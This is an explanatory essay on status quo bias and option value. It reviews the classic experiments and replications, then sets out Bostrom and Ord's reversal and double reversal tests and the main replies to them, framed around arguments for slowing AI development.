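# The reversal test for status quo bias, applied to arguments for keeping options open

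## What are status quo bias and option value, and why do they meet in arguments about AI?

Status quo bias is an unwarranted preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices available. Both ideas come mainly from economics and the psychology of decisions, and both come up in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence should advance. Someone who wants to hold back AI progress "to keep our options open" is claiming option value, and a critic can answer that this person is merely showing status quo bias.

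A legislature might have to decide whether to let companies train a much more powerful AI system next year. One member wants to wait. She argues that the system may change work, research and warfare in ways that nobody can undo, and that in five years people will know more about how to control it and can still build it then. Her opponent replies that the same argument could have been made against the steam engine. He also notices that she doesn't want to withdraw the AI systems people already use, and he suspects that her caution is really attachment to the present. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) turned this kind of suspicion into a method, in which anyone who thinks a quantity should go neither up nor down has to explain why its present value is best.

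The member's side of the argument has careful defenders. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith starts from the premise that making AI safe takes time, so people who cannot slow down may build dangerous systems before they know how to control them. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, puts special weight on "giving ourselves the option to engage in capability restraint", meaning the ability to slow or limit the development of more powerful systems if stronger evidence of danger arrives. Carlsmith also concedes that delay would postpone large benefits to people now alive, and that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. This reasoning does not depend on a preference for the present state of things. Whether the same is true of everyone who argues for keeping options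 open depends on what status quo bias is and how strong the evidence for it is.

### When a preference for the present is a mistake

Many writers use "status quo bias" for any tendency to keep things as they are. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord use it only for the cognitive error of wrongly judging one option better than another because it is the status quo. The critic in the legislature needs this narrower meaning, because keeping things as they are is often sensible. Few people doubt that metric units are better than American ones, yet the cost of changing every road sign, tool and textbook may exceed the gain. A worker may keep a tolerable job because finding out whether another is better would take months. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) list such reasons in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*: the cost of switching, uncertainty about the alternatives, and the effort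 of analysing a decision afresh when an earlier analysis may still hold.

To detect status quo bias, an experimenter has to keep the options the same and change only which one is the existing option. If people's choices then change too, they depend partly on which option is the status quo. Just watching people stay with what they have isn't enough, because they may like it.

### The experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments: shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was a sum of money. Others read that a significant part of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and fees for moving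 it would be insignificant. No student saw more than one version.

Among students told they had inherited money, 32% chose to invest in municipal bonds. The share was 47% among those told they had inherited municipal bonds, and 21% among those told they had inherited one of the other investments. The groups were small (only 19 students were told they had inherited the bonds), but each of the other three investments was also most popular when it was the inherited one. Across the whole questionnaire, the researchers compared 66 such options. They found that 46 were chosen most often when they were the status quo, less often when no option was, and least often when another option was. Unpopular options gained the most from being the status quo. From the pooled answers, the researchers estimated that an option chosen by a quarter of people from a neutral list of four would be chosen by about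 38% if it were the status quo.

Another of their questions is closer to the dispute about AI, because it concerned a quantity that could go up or down. Students played a water commissioner who divides a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. They all read the same facts about demand, but the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. The students' average allocations were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000, respectively. They moved a good way from the inherited figure, but it still influenced them. It is hard to say how much of that influence was error, since a new commissioner might reasonably suppose that the old one knew something.

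The students were not paid for their answers, and the samples were small. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the original tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. They preregistered their hypotheses and reran four of the questions online with American participants, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second. The bias reappeared in the questions about investments, a road-safety budget and a choice between academic jobs. As predicted, each of the four investments drew the most support when it was the status quo and the least when it was an alternative to it, though for the two kinds of company shares the differences were too small to rule out chance. The fourth question was about the colour of a new car. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found the bias for every colour, but the replication found little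 or none.

The colour question may have failed to show the bias because most people know which colour they like and can change the order with one word to the dealer. The other questions leave room for readers to imagine difficulties and risks that the text does not mention, such as having to move house for a new job. Xiao and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, which they could not test, and they advise caution about calling the bias pervasive. If they are right, some of what the questionnaires measured was ordinary prudence, because the wording did not rule out those difficulties and risks.

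Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, tested the bias with real money at the University of St Andrews. Each participant chose one lottery and then played it. The safer lottery paid £2, £4 or £6. The riskier one had the same average payout and a higher top prize. When participants were offered only these two, 34% chose the riskier one. In another group, everyone started with a printed card for the riskier lottery, which they could ask the experimenters to exchange at their desk, and 61% kept it.

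The jump from 34% to 61% overstates the effect somewhat, because the participants with cards also saw a third, inferior lottery, added to study something else. Among participants who saw all three lotteries but held no card, 45% took the riskier one, so the card itself accounts for perhaps 16 percentage points. In this fairer comparison, support for the safer lottery fell from 54% without a card to 37% with one, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

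Of those who held the card and gave a usable reason, 68% mentioned the size of the top prize or a taste for risk, compared with 31% of those who chose from the plain pair. Only one person in the card group mentioned convenience. Most of those who kept the card seem to have thought about the choice and found a respectable reason for keeping what they already had. A sincere argument for the present pace of AI could likewise come from status quo bias.

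### Evidence from customers and employees

Outside the laboratory, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply. They surveyed Californian customers who fell into two groups, one with far fewer interruptions than the other, and asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. One of the six was the customer's existing service. The percentages, as Bostrom and Ord report them, are nearly symmetrical:

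| Customers' existing service | Chose their existing service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

It is hard to believe that tastes alone differ enough to produce both rows of the table. The people who happened to receive poor service would also have to be people who prefer poor service at a lower price. Taste may explain part of the difference, since households adapt, and a family used to power cuts may own candles and a gas stove.

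Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked for status quo bias in the health insurance choices of Harvard employees, using new staff as a comparison group because they had no existing plan to keep. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 22.7% of recent joiners chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 43.1% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Recent joiners were less likely to choose it in every age group, and under 4% of employees changed plans in a typical year. This is weaker evidence of error than the experiments, because changing plans may mean leaving a trusted doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan that kept the free choice of doctor, long-standing members moved to it in significant numbers.

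In the best-known demonstration of status quo bias, experimenters gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group large Swiss chocolate bars, then let anyone exchange one for the other by holding up a card. Because the gifts were assigned by chance, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but about 90% kept what they had. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, meaning that people find a thing more desirable once they own it. This demonstration is also the easiest to explain away, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts within a few minutes, and keeping a mug out of fondness is not a mistake. Bostrom and Ord point out that this explanation does not apply to ethical judgements about what would be best for everyone. Those judgements require assessing all the consequences, and the assessor's own fondness for the present is at most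 a small one.

### Loss aversion

One cause of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose one electricity service is more reliable and another is cheaper by exactly enough to make up for the difference. An outsider would value them equally. A customer of the first service who considers switching sees a loss of reliability and a gain in money, and if losses count double, switching looks like a mistake. A customer of the second service sees a loss of money and a gain in reliability, and so also stays.

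People judge losses against a starting point, and a change of wording can move that point. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One was certain to save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody. When participants read the outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain programme. A second group read the same outcomes as deaths, and 78% preferred the gamble.

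Loss aversion cannot be the whole cause, because the road-safety budget question mentions neither gains nor losses, yet the bias appeared there in the original study and in both rounds of the replication. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also point to people's tendency to stay close to a starting figure, their wish to justify past decisions, and the stronger regret they feel when a bad outcome follows from something they did. That last cause is similar to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. Omission bias may explain some of the same results.

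### Keeping an option open

A traveller who pays £40 extra for a refundable ticket is buying option value. She gets the same seat on the same train, plus the right to cancel for a refund. The extra £40 is well spent only if she might learn something before the journey that would make her cancel, and if the railway would really return her money.

The case for waiting is strongest before an irreversible step. The owner of an ancient wood can leave it standing this year and fell it next year, but cannot fell it this year and restore it the next. A step can be irreversible in one respect and repairable in another, since the timber will grow again but the ancient wood will not. Economists use the narrower term quasi-option value for the gain from being able to use later information because an irreversible step has not yet been taken.

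In both examples, keeping the option open costs money. The traveller pays her £40, and the owner goes a year without income from the timber. Keeping options open can also require action. A house buyer who waits may lose the house. Carlsmith compares the ability to restrain AI with brakes that people have yet to build, and building them would be a considerable change.

In the legislature, option value and status quo bias are rival explanations of the same vote. A member who wants to wait has a good reason if waiting would preserve valuable choices, and the charge of bias then fails. But she may still be biased if she reached for that reason because the present felt safe, even though she believes what she says. We can't use the experiments to choose between these explanations. In them, people leaned towards the existing option when there was little or no reason to prefer it, but the researchers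 had removed, as far as they could, the uncertainty and the burdens of change that make up most of the argument about AI.

Applying them is also difficult because "the present" can mean several things when something is already changing. The level of AI progress is how capable systems are at a given time. The rate is how fast they improve. The date is when a given capability arrives. If the rate stays the same, the level keeps rising. If the legislature freezes the level, the rate falls to zero and the date of every further capability is pushed back. Her opponent, who wants development to continue at its usual speed, is also defending a status quo.

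## How do the reversal test and the double reversal test work?

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for a dispute about human intelligence, where the present value is easier to identify than it is with AI progress. Suppose scientists have developed a medically safe and affordable way to raise intelligence, for example by genetic engineering. Many people think the long-term consequences would not be good on balance. They say cleverer people might get bored more quickly, compete harder with one another or invent worse weapons. If only some people had access to the treatment, they might oppress the rest. Other critics doubt that anyone would gain if everyone improved together. One asks what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there.

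Nobody can settle this by calculation, because the social and political effects of such a change are too hard to forecast, and even with a perfect forecast people might disagree about whether the result was good. They have to rely partly on intuition, and each side can accuse the other of bias, since the novelty of enhancement may put off its opponents and attract its supporters. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to examine these intuitions without first predicting the future.

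### The reversal test, step by step

The test starts from a person who thinks that a proposed change to some parameter, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.

1. Ask the person about a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction. Would it be good to lower human intelligence by some safe method?
2. If the answer is yes, the person thinks the parameter is too high at present. This is a consistent view, and the test goes no further.
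3. If the answer is no, the person has to explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter".
4. If the person has no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Most opponents of enhancement would probably reach the third step. Almost everyone would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint. Someone who thinks that slightly more intelligence and slightly less would both be bad seems to believe that the present level is a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord find it rather odd to believe this without a reason.

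The test applies only to judgements about consequences, so it does not address the view that parents have no right to alter a child's genes, whatever the results. The parameter must also come in degrees. The test cannot be applied to abolishing a monarchy, for example, because that change has no opposite.

### Why the present value is unlikely to be a local optimum

Someone who rejects both increasing and decreasing a parameter has to justify that position, because it implies that the present value is a local optimum. If the parameter can take many values and only a few of them are local optima, the present value probably isn't one of the few.

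A made-up example shows how big the coincidence is. A parameter runs from 0 to 100, and the goodness of its consequences rises and falls smoothly, with three equally high, symmetric peaks at 20, 50 and 80. If the present value is 50.3, changing it by 1 in either direction makes things worse, because 51.3 and 49.3 are both further from the peak at 50. But if the present value is 50.8, lowering it by 1 is an improvement, because 49.8 is closer to the peak.

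The same reasoning works for a step of any size. Suppose the present value lies a distance d above the nearest peak, and the step has size h. A step up leads further from the peak. A step down does so only if it overshoots the peak by more than d, which requires h to be more than twice d. Below the peak, the same is true with up and down exchanged. So change is bad in both directions only when the present value lies within half a step of a peak.

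Each peak therefore has a stretch around it, one step long, in which someone could correctly reject both changes. With steps of 1, the three stretches cover about 3% of the 100 units. With steps of 10, they cover about 30%. This is why Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test tends to give a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large. It is not very surprising for someone to reject both a doubling and a halving of human intelligence, so one has to ask about small changes to seriously challenge that person's position.

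These percentages assume, among other things, that the curve has few peaks. If it had thirty narrow ones, even a step of 1 in either direction would make things worse at about 30% of values. Bostrom and Ord expect that a parameter will typically have only a few peaks, which is plausible for many quantities but not guaranteed.

A second assumption is that the present value is effectively random. If a homeowner has set her heating to 20 degrees after trying several other temperatures, it is no coincidence that she would dislike both 19 and 21. The argument from coincidence works best when the present value came about for reasons that have little to do with what would be best now.

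The reversal test also applies only when the present value is not at either end of its range. A town with no measles cases can't have fewer, so nobody there can reject a change in both directions. The end of a range can also be the best value without that being a coincidence, as zero is for measles cases.

Even where all of this holds, 3% is only a starting estimate of the probability that the present value lies at a peak, made before considering any reason to think it does. A good reason can easily outweigh it.

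### What follows from failing the test

Failing the test does not prove that the proposed change would be good. When a parameter is away from its peaks, some small change would be an improvement, but it could be in either direction. In the made-up example, raising the parameter helps at about half of the values and lowering it helps at the other half. Bostrom and Ord can argue for enhancement because they add a judgement that nearly everyone shares, that lowering intelligence would be bad. If that is right, and the present level is not a local optimum, then raising intelligence a little would be good. An opponent could avoid this conclusion by deciding that less intelligence would be better, though few would want to.

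Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes the reversal test as a good but fallible guide, and points out that failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for status quo bias. A farmer may be right about when to sow without being able to say why, and someone who is biased may still have a sound justification. A more direct sign of bias, according to Nebel, is that the person would lose the preference on learning that the preferred option was not the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser could check for this with inherited investments, but nobody can do so with human intelligence, because everyone knows roughly what the present level is.

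The explanation in the third step doesn't have to show that the present value is ideal. Ordinary reasons against changing it, such as transition costs, may be enough. Bostrom and Ord consider four replies their opponents could make, based on evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics. But critics of status quo bias usually give no weight to the mere fact that something has existed for a long time or that people have already spent money on it.

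Bostrom and Ord also argue that if people change their minds after taking the test, status quo bias must have affected their original judgement. Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, suggest checking this with an experiment in which people apply the test to cognitive enhancement and researchers see whether their views change. Such an experiment would be useful, but a change of mind could have other causes. The question about lowering intelligence might remind people of benefits they had forgotten, or embarrass them into agreeing. Caviola and colleagues also warn that the existence of a bias cannot by itself refute an objection. For example, someone may first fear new weapons because they dislike novelty, and still be right that the weapons are dangerous.

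The reversal test places a burden of proof only on someone who has already judged that raising the parameter would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too. A person who says "I don't know", or who prefers to think about another issue, such as global warming, has made neither judgement and owes no explanation. The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann misdescribes this burden in *If and Then* (2007), where he objects that the test puts it on the wrong people. He points out that those who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, and complains that Bostrom and Ord demand a justification from people who merely decline to prepare for a speculative future of enhanced humans.

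Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of a false dichotomy, in which people must either believe that human nature cannot be improved or endorse enhancement. The test itself allows other positions, since a person can answer it without claiming that the present value is ideal. But Bostrom and Ord also call the objections to enhancement "extremely implausible" once the bias is removed. That verdict depends on their rejecting the four replies, because failing the test would not be enough to justify it.

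### When opposing both changes is reasonable

Bostrom and Ord give an example in which they would side with the status quo. Suppose a treatment would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so the change would be expensive, and there is no obvious benefit if everyone grows together. Making everyone shorter would be a nuisance for the same reasons. A person who rejects both changes can say why, and passes. (The example is deliberately unrealistic. In practice, rising average height accompanies better nutrition, and Bostrom and Ord think we should welcome it.)

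A concern for equality can make the status quo a local optimum without any bias. Suppose someone's welfare is exactly average in an equal society. If a rise in intelligence makes her better off, she moves ahead of the others, and if her intelligence falls, she drops behind them. Either change makes society less equal, which gives anyone who cares about equality a reason to leave her as she is. This reason doesn't apply to people who are already privileged, because raising their intelligence would widen the gap but lowering it would narrow the gap. Bostrom and Ord therefore ask those who object to enhancement for the wealthy whether society would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. Anyone who says no must think that the loss of ability matters more than the gain in equality, and must then explain why a gain in ability would not matter more than a loss of equality.

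A person can also pass the test by wanting a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", meaning they should accept traits in their children that they did not choose. The parameter here is how much control parents have over their children's traits. Parents already have a good deal, through their choice of partner, embryo screening, diet in pregnancy and upbringing. Sandel seems to think they should have less than they do now, and if so, Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass.

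The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, took a position that is harder to defend. Its report *Beyond Therapy* described several possible problems with much longer lives, then noted that this reasoning might imply that people already live too long and that society should undo some of the past century's gains. The council said that it did not favour shorter lives and did not regard the present average lifespan as ideal. It added that life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum lifespan had hardly changed, and did not discuss the question further.

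Bostrom and Ord think that the council should have gone on to decide whether shorter lives would be better, the present lifespan is exactly right, or longer lives would be better after all. Any of these answers would have made its position easier to judge. The council has some defence, because it raised possible problems rather than giving a settled verdict, and it had *substantially* longer lives in mind. The test is weaker for large changes, so the council could consistently doubt that people should live to 150 and still welcome another two or three years, though it did not say whether it would.

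Bostrom and Ord also concede that their method may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human nature. They suggest that people have had more practice thinking about economic change, and so may already be less biased about it.

### The poisoned water

An opponent of change may easily answer the reversal test by appealing to costs or risks, and it is hard to tell whether she has weighed them fairly. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test, a two-stage thought experiment, for such cases.

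Suppose a poison has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it.

Many years later, the poison is about to disappear from the water. People's brains will slowly recover, but the effect of the therapy will remain, so if nobody does anything, everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent this by pouring more poison into the water, or by having surgery to keep everyone's intelligence where it is.

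Made-up figures make the comparison easier to follow:

| Stage | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison arrives, before the therapy | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| People take the therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| Poison disappears | 0 | +10 | 110 |

People in the last row are where they would have been if they had taken the therapy and there had been no poison. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to stay at 110 rather than return to 100, it would also have been good to go from 100 to 110.

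The general form of the double reversal test begins with someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a parameter would be bad. Imagine that some natural factor is about to move the parameter in one direction. Would it be good to intervene to keep the parameter where it is? If so, imagine that the natural factor is about to vanish. Would it now be good to undo the intervention? If not, there is "a strong prima facie case" for making the intervention even if the natural factor never appears, meaning a case that stands unless someone finds a good enough reason against it. This result is stronger than the reversal test's because it favours a particular change instead of only casting suspicion on the person who rejects it.

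The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present value of the parameter and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In the ordinary debate about enhancement these are the same, because intelligence will stay at 100 if people do nothing. Once the poison arrives, people have to act to keep intelligence at 100, and later it will rise to 110 unless they act again. Someone attached to the present value would then put the poison back, while someone attached to leaving things alone would have refused the therapy and accepted the brain damage. Most people would do neither, so it is hard to maintain that 100 is the best level.

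The double reversal test does not remove every possible distortion. In the second stage, intelligence rises if people do nothing, so a reluctance to do harm by acting may strengthen the feeling that nobody should poison the water. Bostrom and Ord grant that causing an outcome and allowing it may differ morally, but they say it is very hard to find a decisive difference in the expected consequences.

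They also argue that the story already includes the costs and risks. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer children whether the rise in intelligence came from the poison vanishing or from a deliberate programme of enhancement. People who still think it would be wrong to restore the poison have presumably decided that these burdens are worth accepting.

The double reversal test does not always favour change. Suppose that something threatens to make everyone shorter, and people take growth hormone to stay at their present height. When the threat passes, they may well have reason to stop taking the hormone, because extra height would be no use to them. The answer to the second question, whether to reverse the intervention, is then yes, and the test provides no case for making people taller. With lifespan, the second answer is probably no. If a pollutant threatened to shorten healthy lives,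 most people would welcome a treatment that slowed ageing by enough to compensate. When the pollutant disappeared, few would take up heavy smoking to avoid living longer than before.

### The story repeated

One possible reply is that deliberate enhancement would set a different precedent. People who take the therapy with no poison have decided to improve themselves rather than treat an injury, and they might go on to enhance themselves further. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord say that anyone who makes this reply must show both that deliberate enhancement would be significantly more likely to lead to further enhancement than the poisoning story is, and that further enhancement would be bad.

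Bostrom and Ord test the second claim by repeating the story. One poison after another enters the environment. Each time, people take a therapy that makes up for the damage, and intelligence rises when the poison later disappears. With the figures in the table, average intelligence would be 130 after three rounds. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should at any point refuse the therapy, or keep the poison to prevent the next rise.

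This is a fair challenge to someone who fears further enhancement but cannot say what would be wrong with it. It doesn't show that the series should continue forever. If the curve has peaks, each round moves people closer to one, and near the top the next increase would do more harm than good. Someone who can give a reason to expect a peak at 120 has answered the challenge.

### Objections to the double reversal test

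Christian Weidemann objected in 2009 that the double reversal test, though sometimes useful, can confuse the issue. For many kinds of enhancement, the practical questions may be how large the transition costs are, how they compare with the benefits, and whether anyone can guarantee the result. A scenario that assumes a safe and affordable therapy leaves out most of these questions.

For example, suppose the therapy itself reduces welfare by 6 units, avoiding a fall from 100 to 90 is worth 8, and a rise from 100 to 110 is worth only 4. When the poison arrives, people should take the therapy, because they lose 6 to avoid losing 8. When the poison disappears, they should accept the extra 4, which now involves no further loss. These are the two answers that are supposed to support enhancement. But if there had never been a poison, they would have been right to refuse the therapy, because they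 would have lost 6 to gain 4.

Bostrom and Ord can reply that they specified an affordable therapy, and that the argument works if its cost is small enough. That is true, and reasonable for the case they chose. When the cost is high or unknown, the thought experiment can still show, against an opponent who denies it, that it would be better to *be* at the higher level. But two confident answers about the poisoned water do not settle whether reaching that level is worth the cost.

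Nordmann admits that his charge of a false dichotomy does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test. He objects instead that Bostrom and Ord ignore approaches to ethics that start from people's place in history rather than from consequences or duties. On such a view, a human being is not a collection of separate parameters that someone can adjust one at a time, each towards its best value.

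Part of this objection has an answer. Someone can accept the therapy and refuse the poison without thinking of people as collections of parameters, and anyone who does both has already made the two comparisons the argument needs. Bostrom and Ord also don't have to assume that intelligence is isolated from everything else. If greater intelligence would damage friendship or family life, people should consider that consequence before they decide to let the poison disappear.

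Nordmann's emphasis on history raises a more serious difficulty. People who reach 110 by one route have recovered from a disaster, while those who reach it by the other have decided to redesign themselves. If this difference affects how good the result is, approval of the first outcome does not carry over to the second. Bostrom and Ord recognise that someone might think the value of a state of affairs depends on how it came about, but they mainly set the possibility aside. A critic who relies on it still has to explain what is worse about the second history, since the people in both have the same abilities and have taken the same therapy.

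## How can someone who opposes change in both directions answer the test?

Someone who opposes change in both directions owes an explanation. Bostrom and Ord consider four that their opponents might give and argue that none succeeds for human intelligence. Other philosophers have since added more. Some of these explanations imply that the present value is the best one nearby, while others allow that a better value exists but deny that people should try to reach it.

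### Evolutionary adaptation

If human hearts were too small for human bodies, people with slightly larger hearts would have survived and reproduced more often, and the average size would have risen over many generations. The present ratio is therefore probably close to the best one, and anyone who thinks it is wrong has to explain why natural selection did not produce the improvement. This answers the argument from coincidence, because other heart sizes have, in effect, been tested, just as the homeowner tried other temperatures before settling on 20 degrees.

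Bostrom and Ord accept the reply for hearts but not for intelligence. They think it works only if four conditions are all met. The trait must play the same role today as it did in the Pleistocene, the long period in which humans evolved, and having more of it must have the same drawbacks. Evolution must have had enough time to find the best level of the trait. Finally, whatever helped people reproduce must also make their lives go well.

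A sweet tooth fails the first condition, because it helped people who seldom found sugar and harms people who can get it easily. Intelligence fails it too, since reading, arithmetic and sustained abstract thought matter far more now than they did on the savanna. Some drawbacks of a larger brain also matter less now. It uses more energy, which was a serious problem when food was scarce, and a larger head made birth more dangerous before doctors could perform caesarean sections. As for time, some traits may be useful only when fully developed and harmful at every stage before that. Natural selection may never produce them, though a genetic engineer who knows the goal could work backwards from it. And a capacity for cruelty may have helped some of our ancestors leave more descendants while doing disastrous harm to everyone's welfare.

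Besides defeating the reply, the point about costs may turn an appeal to evolution against enhancement into a reason to expect that larger brains would be better. If hunger and difficult births once limited brain size and now matter much less, the best size is probably larger than it was. This reason isn't conclusive, because the best brain for leaving descendants was not necessarily the best brain for living well.

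### Transition costs

Someone who opposes a change because of the burden of making it can admit that the present value of a parameter is not a local optimum. For example, someone can support keeping customary units in the United States without claiming that they are better than metric ones.

If people became more intelligent, schools might have to rewrite their curricula, and some games would become too easy. Lawmakers might want to revise the tax code, because they keep rules simple partly so that people can learn them. Enhanced children might not get on with parents of ordinary ability. Bostrom and Ord answer that schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons and that people can easily invent new games. Lawmakers would have the opportunity to make the tax code more complicated, but they would not have to take it. Clever children already grow up with less clever parents, which hardly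 shows that it would be better if the children were less able. Above all, society would go through these disruptions once and keep the benefits permanently.

How much that last point matters depends on the amounts. If a change brings a one-time loss of C and a gain of b every year, the gains equal the loss after C/b years. With a loss of 50 units and a gain of 2 units a year, that takes 25 years. The change is worth making if the gain lasts for centuries, but not if people will replace the whole system in ten years.

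Transition costs can also make small changes undesirable. Replacing every road sign costs about the same whether the new unit is slightly or much better than the old one. Suppose a step of size h in the right direction brings a gain of g × h, and any step costs a fixed amount F. The step is worth taking only if h is larger than F/g. Smaller steps make things worse in both directions, even when the present value is far from a peak. The reversal test is hardest to answer for people who reject small changes, and a fixed cost gives them an answer. But it is a weak argument against enhancement, because most of the costs that Bostrom and Ord list would grow with the size of the change. For example, a slight rise in intelligence would hardly disrupt a school.

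A thought experiment by Nebel can help check whether someone's real reason for opposing a change is the expense and disruption of making it. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The road signs reverse themselves, drivers wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right, and nobody makes mistakes that they would not have made before. A person who opposed the switch only because of the expense and disruption should now have no objection. If she still objects, she has some other reason or status quo bias.

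### Risk

Sometimes nobody knows how the consequences vary with the parameter. Bostrom and Ord draw two possible curves for the same parameter. A small change makes things a little better under one curve and much worse under the other. Someone who is sure that the present value is not a peak may still sensibly leave it alone. For example, if there is a 90% chance of gaining 2 units and a 10% chance of losing 30, the expected result is a loss of 1.2 units (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2).

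One answer is that the possible loss from the change is much larger than the possible gain. Uncertainty alone does not show this, since events may also turn out far better than expected. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans with much smaller brains, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. They could not have foreseen modern technology, let alone literature, music and humour. People today may be just as unable to picture what greater intelligence would bring.

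The story shows that large benefits can be hard to imagine beforehand, but it is weaker evidence that they are likely, because we tell it knowing that it has gone well so far. If a tribe had become clever enough to destroy itself and had done so, nobody would be left to tell its story.

Even people who think society should give extra weight to avoiding losses have to count the dangers that greater intelligence might reduce, such as pandemics and threats that nobody has understood yet. The reply from risk therefore has to show that the expected losses from changing are larger than the expected gains, once the dangers of staying put are included. A long list of frightening possibilities doesn't show this. Bostrom and Ord suspect that the harms of enhancement are easier to picture than the benefits, and that this adds to the effect of loss aversion.

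### Person-affecting ethics

On a person-affecting view, benefits and harms matter only if they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Suppose parents select one embryo over another because it will probably grow into a more intelligent person. The selection doesn't make their child better off, because without it they would have had a different child. An opponent of enhancement can therefore say that the parents' choice benefits nobody.

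By the same reasoning, parents who selected an embryo for lower intelligence would harm nobody. Bostrom and Ord point out that most people would think it bad to select embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. Those who think so must have some further reason, and that reason may well support selecting for higher intelligence too. For example, they may be worried about the effect on people who already exist, but those people could benefit from a more capable younger generation, which could look after them better in old age and find more cures for their diseases.

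The view also fits badly with opposing change in both directions. If neither choice helps or harms anyone who counts, the natural attitude to both is indifference, but the person taking the test has said that both changes would be bad.

When the treatment is for people who already exist, they would benefit, and on a person-affecting view that counts in its favour. The reply regains some force if the treatment is so radical that it turns someone into a different person, which might be bad for the person she was. Bostrom and Ord compare this with growing up, which changes children's minds profoundly but which nobody thinks is bad for them. But a small child has few settled friendships and projects to lose, and an adult may reasonably care about keeping hers. The reply is therefore most useful against very large changes, for which the reversal test is less conclusive anyway.

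### Attempts that backfire

People can only try to change average intelligence, not set it directly, and an attempt may backfire, leaving things worse than before. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, therefore rewords the reversal test to concern attempts to change a parameter.

Someone can reject attempts to raise or lower average intelligence while believing that the present level is too low. Suppose it would be better if the average were 110 instead of 100. A treatment has a 70% chance of achieving this, which would be worth 10 units, and a 30% chance of causing damage worth −30. The expected value of trying is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, so the attempt would be a mistake. Trying to lower intelligence would also be a mistake, since even success would do harm. More generally, if success brings a gain of G and backfiring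 a loss of L, the attempt is worth making only when the chance of success is above L/(G + L), which is 75% in this example.

In Bostrom and Ord's example of risk, people may reach the new value and find its consequences worse than they hoped. When an attempt backfires, they may never reach the new value.

Clarke also disputes what a defender of the present value has to prove. Bostrom and Ord ask why our position "cannot be improved", which sounds like a demand for proof that it is a local optimum. Clarke thinks good reasons against moving in either direction are enough. Bostrom and Ord's view of transition costs shows that they partly agree. But their argument from coincidence works only against someone who claims an optimum, because it is no coincidence if two attempts to change a complicated system would both probably go wrong.

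Clarke also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose. The rewording suggests one reason. When people have no reliable way to change a parameter, almost anyone, biased or not, can give a good reason for rejecting attempts to move it in either direction.

Many attempts at improvement risk backfiring, because people often want to change one thing and can only adjust another. The philosopher Nicholas Agar imagines a treatment that increases a mother's empathy, meant to make her more moral. She then steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it to pay for a better education for her child. The treatment has increased her empathy as planned, but it has worsened her moral judgement, which depends on a balance between empathy and other things.

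Browne and Clarke (2019), in *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, find the objection much weaker than opponents of enhancement suppose. Those opponents cite the communist bloc's planned economies and the Bush administration's attempt to turn Iraq and Afghanistan into liberal democracies, but the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage were also radical changes, and they largely succeeded. New methods are not always more dangerous than old ones either. Torture is an ancient way of obtaining information that often produces false confessions, whereas HIV drugs are recent, safe and effective. Anyone who approves of past innovations but expects new ones to backfire has to explain the difference, or Browne and Clarke will suspect status quo bias.

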